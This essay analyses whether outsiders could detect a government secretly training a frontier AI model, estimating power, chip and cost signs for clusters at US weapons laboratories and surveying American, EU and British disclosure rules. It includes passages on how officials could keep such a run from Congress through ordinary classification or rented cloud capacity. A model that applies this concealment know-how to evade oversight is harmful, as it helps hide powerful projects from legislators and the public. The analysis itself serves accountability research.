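Detection is somewhat harder when a government is suspected of running a secret site in its own country. The government controls the land, employs many of the people who would normally investigate, and can classify records that a company would have to file.

**Buildings.** A new data hall at Los Alamos or Oak Ridge is as visible to satellites as one in Memphis. FAS points out that images taken before the roof goes on can hint at how many rows of racks will fit inside. But a large computer building would attract less suspicion at a weapons laboratory than on an empty stretch of desert.

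Outsiders would also have fewer documents to work from. Epoch AI relies on local building permits, which federal agencies generally do not need, though state air-pollution rules normally still apply to their generators. Epoch AI also sometimes uses drone footage to see whether a site is operating, but aviation authorities have restricted drone flights over Los Alamos and Oak Ridge since 2017.

**Heat.** An analyst could count the cooling units at a laboratory as easily as at a company's site to estimate how much power the computers use. Thermal images might show that the machines were running. Teague and colleagues mention a commercial satellite that can take such images day and night, with pixels 3.5 metres across. But weapons simulations and AI training produce the same kind of heat, and a laboratory's computers are supposed to be busy all the time.

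A data centre uses a large, steady supply of electricity day and night, unlike an office, which uses less after working hours. Other businesses also do this, including cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 such mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts, some as large as 500 megawatts. A utility that saw such a load could suspect computing but would not know what kind.

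A national laboratory's utility already knows that the laboratory runs supercomputers. Oak Ridge gets its power from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility. Utility records can still become public, as the Utah Data Center's water records did, but they would help outsiders estimate the machine's size, not determine its purpose. Scher and Thiergart think that even inspectors with site access would probably struggle to tell what a chip was doing from its power use if the owner wanted to mislead them.

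Researchers can trace most AI chips to an owner. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips. Another 1.1 million are attributed to China, and about 3.4 million belong to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which sets a rough limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

That limit does not apply to a government that rents chips from a large company. Those chips would already be in the traced total under Amazon's or Microsoft's name, so outsiders would see no gap. A direct purchase by a laboratory would be easier to see, but such orders are becoming normal, and outsiders could not tell from an order whether the laboratory planned to train a frontier model, adapt somebody else's or just run one.

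### A 130-megawatt cluster at a laboratory

Suppose the US government installed 100,000 H100-equivalents at an existing laboratory site. A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the servers alone would need:

100,000 ÷ 8 × 10.2 kW ≈ 130 MW

With networking, the total comes to about 145 megawatts, and Epoch AI's usual allowances for cooling and other losses would raise it to between 175 and 205. Teague and colleagues use 150. Newer chips could bring the whole site down to about 90 megawatts for the same performance, so 130 is a reasonable middle figure for an unknown mixture of hardware. At 35 per cent utilisation and 16-bit precision, the cluster could provide this much compute in 100 days:

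10^5 × 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10^6 s ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

This is more than twice what El Capitan could do in the same time, about 60 per cent of the estimate for Grok 4, and less than a quarter of the forum guess for a leading model of 2026. A run ten times larger, at 3 × 10^27 FLOP, would be well above that guess. The government would need a million H100-equivalents and about 1,300 megawatts to finish it in 100 days.

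The table scales up published figures for smaller or similar sites. The costs are based on Epoch AI's typical figure of $30 billion per gigawatt, and the cooling towers are assumed to be the size of Google's in Omaha.

| Sign | 100,000 chips | One million chips | Would it identify AI training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | One hall of about 20,000 square metres | A campus ten times that size | No |
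| Cooling | Five or six large towers | About 50 large towers | No |
| Electricity | 130 MW | 1,300 MW, enough for over a million homes | No |
| Chips | 0.5 per cent of the 20.2 million | 5 per cent | It would suggest AI, but not training |
| Cost | About $4 billion | About $39 billion | No |
| Specialist staff | Perhaps a few hundred | Similar, with many more builders and operators | Possibly, if they were known for training models |
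| A leak from the project | Would reveal what the source knew | The same, with more possible sources | Yes, if the source knew the workload |

Outsiders would notice the construction of the smaller cluster. It would need more than the 85 megawatts that Livermore's whole computing centre can supply after its upgrade, so the government would have to add power lines and substations there. The cluster would still look like an unusually large laboratory supercomputer. Oak Ridge plans a classified building of nearly this size, at 70 to 100 megawatts.

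The million-chip site would be on the scale of Colossus 2 and far larger than anything at a weapons laboratory. Outsiders could reasonably infer that it was for AI, since no known weapons programme needs so many chips. But they could not tell whether the site was training one huge model or running finished models for thousands of officials, because both jobs use the same chips and need the same cooling.

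Outsiders would have plenty of time to notice either site during construction. FAS cites 18 to 30 months as typical for a data centre, from first concept to operation. The gigawatt-scale sites that Epoch AI followed took between one and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach their first gigawatt, based partly on the companies' own plans.

The training run might last only 100 days, so outsiders could know about a building for two years and learn nothing about the run before it finished. If the government used an existing machine or rented cloud capacity, there would be no new construction to alert outsiders.

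### The people

Hiring is a better clue that a government is training a frontier model than new buildings or cooling towers, because few people know how to build one. Scher estimates the number at thousands to tens of thousands. If a government hired 300 experienced people from a pool of 5,000, it would be taking 6 per cent of the field, and their colleagues would talk about it. A series of job advertisements for people with security clearances and experience of training on tens of thousands of chips would also be a better clue than a contract for the chips.

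If AI researchers stop publishing, that is a weaker sign of a secret project than it was for Flerov in 1942, because AI companies already publish so little. A researcher who stops may have joined a secret project, moved to a more secretive company or just been busy. It would be harder to dismiss several well-known researchers leaving their jobs within the same few months with no known new employer or start-up.

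The Manhattan Project had to move its scientists to Los Alamos. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes how their families travelled under code names and the scientists received cover stories. An AI team does not need to live near its chips, and a government could contract with a company that already employs one. The researchers would then keep their employer, homes and perhaps offices, and outsiders would see no hiring drive. New security clearances would also attract less attention, because some staff at the largest AI companies already have clearances for ordinary government contracts.

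If a secret project used an AI company's existing staff, hiring would be a weaker sign of it, but a leak could be more likely. Colleagues outside the project would notice who had stopped coming to meetings and which chips had become unavailable. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* includes leaks among the objections to keeping a major AI advance secret, because the risk grows with the importance of the work and the number of people who know about it. An AI company's employees may also be less used to secrecy than a laboratory contractor's.

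When a government runs the secret project itself, the treaty studies are less useful on leaks than on any other sign. Scher proposes rewards for whistleblowers, modelled on an American financial programme that has paid out more than $2 billion, and asylum for those who need to leave their country. These ideas assume that some authority outside the project wants the information. An American who revealed a classified AI programme to a newspaper or a foreign government could go to prison, and no treaty body exists to protect them. People have leaked secret programmes anyway, but nobody can predict whether a leak would take a month or a decade.

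The human signs of a secret project may fade as AI systems take over more of the research. Scher expects this to happen to a large extent within several years, after which such a project might need chips but far fewer experts. For now, few enough people could train a frontier model that their movements are worth watching.

### The public, Congress and a rival

The public would probably learn about a large new machine on a laboratory site before it was switched on, from a contract notice or a satellite image. Journalists and researchers could then estimate its power to within a factor of two and its AI capacity somewhat less accurately. They would find it much harder to learn whether it was training a model. Unless an insider told them, they would have to rely on indirect clues such as the choice of chips and the staff's backgrounds.

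Congress can see spending, which satellites cannot detect. The United States publishes the total of its intelligence budget, recently a little over $100 billion a year, but not most of the details. A $4 billion cluster paid for over several years could fit within that total without changing it much. A $39 billion site would change it noticeably, unless a company paid for the construction and the government rented the site, so that the cost appeared gradually as payments for cloud services. Members who can read the classified budget might see either project, but they could not learn what the computer was doing from a heading such as "high-performance computing", and the law determines how much the government must tell them.

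A rival intelligence service can look at the same buildings with better satellites. It can also intercept communications, break into suppliers' networks and recruit people inside the project, none of which a newspaper could legally do. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* presents likely discovery by foreign agencies, particularly China's, as an objection to the idea of a covert project. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about what national intelligence could achieve. Public evidence cannot settle the matter because agencies rarely reveal their findings and almost never disclose what they failed to detect.

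A foreign rival would have the best chance of detecting a secret project if it depended on a commercial AI company, since such companies are easier targets than a classified network. The rival might learn of a training run from a stolen message or a talkative engineer years before American voters did. It could still misjudge the result, because a spy who reported the number of chips and the length of the run would reveal how much compute went into the model but not how capable it was.

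## Whom a government would have to tell

No general American law requires the federal government to tell the public that it has trained an AI model. Several laws require it to tell members of Congress about its most secret programmes, but how many members are told, and when, depends on which agency runs the programme.

### Congress and the most secret programmes

The strictest duties cover special access programmes, which limit access more tightly than the normal rules for Secret or Top Secret information. If NNSA set up a training project as a special access programme, the U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of special access programs* would require it to notify the congressional defense committees and wait 30 days before starting. NNSA also has to send them a report every February that briefly describes each programme and gives its milestones, its cost so far and its expected cost over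 several years.

If the head of NNSA decides that a full report would harm national security, he can leave information out and waive the 30-day wait. He must then give the information and his reasons to the chairman and senior minority member of each defense committee. These are normally the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both chambers, so as few as eight legislators might get the full account. The law sets no deadline for telling them after a waiver, so they could hear about a project only after it was already running.

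The Defense Secretary has less freedom. The U.S. Code's *Special access programs* lets him withhold details from most committee members but does not let him waive the waiting period. A neighbouring section also bars him and the director of national intelligence from limiting the defense committees' access to classified programmes within their jurisdiction.

Intelligence agencies have their own version, called controlled access programmes. Since December 2024, an agency has had to notify Congress before spending money on a new one, according to the U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions*. The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law*, enacted in 2022, applies to secret programmes anywhere else in the government, including any that the president sets up himself.

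| Type of project | Who gets the notice | Before it starts? | Narrowest form |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA special access programme | Defense committees | Yes, 30 days, unless waived | Two leaders of each committee |
| Defense Department special access programme | Defense committees | Yes, 30 days | Full details only to two leaders of each committee |
| Controlled access programme | Intelligence and Appropriations committees; four party leaders in Congress | Yes, with no fixed wait | No narrower form in this provision |
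| Secret programme outside the usual agencies | Four party leaders in Congress | Yes, 30 days, with a briefing before any spending | The same four people |
| Covert action | Intelligence committees | Normally yes | "Gang of Eight" |

The president can limit notice of a covert action to the Gang of Eight if he considers this essential in extraordinary circumstances, according to the Congressional Research Service's *“Gang of Four” Congressional Intelligence Notifications* (2013). The group consists of the four party leaders in Congress and the top Democrat and Republican on each intelligence committee. A covert action is an attempt to influence conditions abroad without revealing the American role. Training a model in the United States would not qualify, but using it to disrupt a rival's AI project, as Harris and Harris suggest, could.

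For other sensitive intelligence work, agencies sometimes brief only the four committee heads, usually orally. No statute provides for this "Gang of Four" practice, but agencies can cite a clause in the U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions* that qualifies their duty to inform the committees by requiring "due regard" for protecting sources and methods.

A legislator who receives one of these briefings may not be able to do much with it. After being briefed on the NSA's warrantless eavesdropping in 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, wrote to Vice President Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not properly evaluate the programme because he could not consult his staff or outside experts. A briefing on a frontier model would be at least as technical. The intelligence committees also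 cannot veto an intelligence activity, since the law does not require their approval to start one, though Congress can refuse to fund it.

A training run on El Capitan might not trigger any of these notices. Much of the laboratories' classified work is done outside special access programmes, and NNSA could treat a large language model for weapons designers as part of ASC, which Congress already funds. Spending laws generally stop the Energy Department from starting programmes that Congress has not funded, but they would apply here only if someone decided that the run was a new programme. Officials who wanted to keep the run from Congress might therefore have a better chance with ordinary classification than with a special access programme.

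### Buildings and purchases

In 1981 the Supreme Court limited how much agencies must publish under the National Environmental Policy Act, the law that requires their environmental reviews. The Navy had built bunkers in Hawaii that could hold nuclear weapons, and local groups wanted an environmental statement about storing them there. The court ruled that the Navy had to consider the effects internally but did not have to publish anything that would reveal whether it planned to store the weapons, because that information was classified.

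An agency could publish the size and power supply of a new computer building without saying what the computer was for. Switching an existing machine from weapons simulation to AI training involves no construction, so it would not normally need a review.

Procurement rules have similar exceptions. An agency can limit competition to chosen suppliers if revealing its needs would compromise national security, but an official must justify the decision in writing. Public databases of federal contracts leave out awards whose details are classified. The companies that run the weapons laboratories buy much of their equipment under their own purchasing systems, which the Energy Department approves, so federal rules on advertising contracts do not apply directly to every laboratory purchase.

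### Restricted Data and AI models

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. Such data is classified automatically, which lawyers call "born secret", and stays classified until the government declassifies it. Congress created the category in 1946, when any physicist might have had a dangerous idea before officials knew about it.

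Ordinary information becomes classified only when an authorised official judges that disclosing it would damage national security. The government must also own the information, control it or have had it produced.

The legal definition of Restricted Data depends on subject matter, so a general AI model does not qualify merely because it is powerful. The government could classify a model that it trained or paid a contractor to train, but only under the ordinary classification rules. It could not use those rules to classify a model that a company developed independently with its own money.

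A laboratory that trained a model on Restricted Data would presumably treat the whole model as Restricted Data, because models can memorise parts of their training data and no reviewer could rule out that warhead dimensions remained in the weights. Only people with the right clearance and a reason to use the model would then have access. Most classified documents become eligible for automatic declassification after 25 years, but Restricted Data does not. Anyone who disclosed it intending to harm the United States could go to prison for life. Staff who advised members of Congress on such a model would need clearances, though the members themselves would not.

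A model trained only on public text is a harder case. It might combine published facts into new details about a weapon, and the Act, read literally, would make those details secret as soon as the model produced them. The closest legal test came in 1979, when the government sued The Progressive, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. The journalist Howard Morland had pieced the explanation together without access to classified documents. A federal judge blocked publication for several months, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material. No higher court decided whether information that private citizens work out can be born secret.

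Biden administration officials may have considered classifying the mathematics behind AI. The investor Marc Andreessen recalled in December 2024 that officials had told him the government classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same with this mathematics. His account is weak evidence of an actual plan, because he opposed the administration's AI policy and was describing a private meeting.

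The main argument for treating some AI discoveries as born secret is that a company's researchers could otherwise publish a dangerous one before any official had judged the risk. They might, for example, discover a training method that made models much better at designing pathogens. If such discoveries were born secret, publishing them would be illegal even if no official had reviewed the work.

It is hard to define which discoveries the category should cover. The 1954 definition covers one kind of weapon and a few rare materials. A training method that improves a model's work on pathogens may also improve its work on vaccines or computer code. A category broad enough to include the dangerous methods would also include much of the ordinary research of American companies, while their foreign competitors continued to publish.

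I see no way for a president to do this alone, because Congress would have to change the statute that defines Restricted Data.

 Any such change would go through Congress in public, so outsiders would at least know that the category existed.

### What the frontier AI laws cover

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, and all three mainly regulate companies. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the California law, defines a frontier developer as a "person" who trains, or starts to train, a general model with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a report on its intended uses and risks.

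All three states exclude lawful federal government activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A company training a model for an agency would still be a frontier developer under these laws, but it would not have to assess the dangers of what the government lawfully did with the model.

Read literally, the California law would count giving the finished model to the agency as deployment, because the agency is a third party. The company would then have to publish a report. It could redact anything that would harm national security, but would have to describe the kind of material it had removed, as far as security allowed. However, the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so an agency might be able to prevent even this report by writing secrecy into the contract.

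Livermore is in California, and a private company operates it. If the laboratory trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, which would take most of the 100-day El Capitan run calculated earlier, the company might fit the definition of a frontier developer. But its federal contract and the Atomic Energy Act would almost certainly override any duty to publish.

New York's amended RAISE Act closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version of the Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, limits "person" to individuals, companies and other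 nongovernmental bodies, which excludes federal agencies. From 2028, auditors would see a company's unredacted safety documents and might notice signs of a government project, but they could not examine the classified part without a clearance.

There is no comparable federal law. The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 does not require companies to share information about their latest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). The order led to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the White House to publish it. The letter describes a confidential process that gives the government priority access to companies' models. The public would learn nothing from this process about the government's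 own AI work.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026, has the same limit. None of its reported terms covers models that the government trains itself or training on classified networks. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, but the Accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Any legal duty to report breaches that came out of the Super Intelligence Force's review, which the Hindustan Times describes, would also fall on companies.

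### The European exclusion

The EU AI Act has a lower threshold than the American state laws. A company that uses more than 10^25 FLOP to train a general-purpose model for the European market must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will.

The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company does the work. If Mistral sold a general model to the public and the French defence ministry adapted a copy for the army, Mistral would still have its duties for the commercial model, but the army's version would be outside the Act. If the ministry later gave that version to the police for ordinary law enforcement, the Act would apply to the new use.

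France would not have to report a model it trained on Asgard solely for its armed forces in any filing to the European Commission. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so the Commission would have little basis for demanding one.

### Parliament in Britain

British ministers have more control than American officials over what legislators learn. The prime minister nominates the nine members of Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, and Parliament appoints them. The committee oversees MI5, MI6, GCHQ and some other intelligence work. Ministers can refuse to give it sensitive information, and the prime minister can remove passages from its reports before publication. Britain has no equivalent of the American rule that an agency must notify legislators and wait 30 days.

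The Atomic Weapons Establishment belongs to the Ministry of Defence, so oversight of a model trained there would fall mainly to the House of Commons Defence Committee. That committee has no legal right to see classified papers and depends on what ministers agree to show it.

Ministers have used this freedom before to hide a large weapons project. During the 1970s, governments of both main parties paid for Chevaline, an upgrade to Britain's Polaris nuclear missiles, without telling Parliament. The defence secretary, Francis Pym, revealed it in January 1980, when the cost had reached about £1 billion. In 1987 the journalist Duncan Campbell reported that the government had also not told the Public Accounts Committee about Zircon, a planned spy satellite expected to cost about £500 million. Either budget would have covered the El Capitan contract, before adjusting for inflation.

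### Who would know

If NNSA trained a frontier model as a special access programme, NNSA's leadership, the White House, the laboratory's managers and at least the senior members of the defense committees should know. If an intelligence agency ran the project, the intelligence and appropriations committees should know instead of the defense committees, though some members might hear only a general description. In either case, the agency's inspector general could investigate, but would need a reason to do so.

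If a company did the training, its own executives and engineers would also have to know, and perhaps a few directors. State regulators and outside auditors might know that the company had a classified contract without knowing that it involved training a model. In Britain, the group could consist of a few ministers, officials and contractors, and include no legislators outside the government.

Congress would be least likely to hear about a run classified at the ordinary Secret level on a machine NNSA already owned, because its committees might see only another year of ASC spending.
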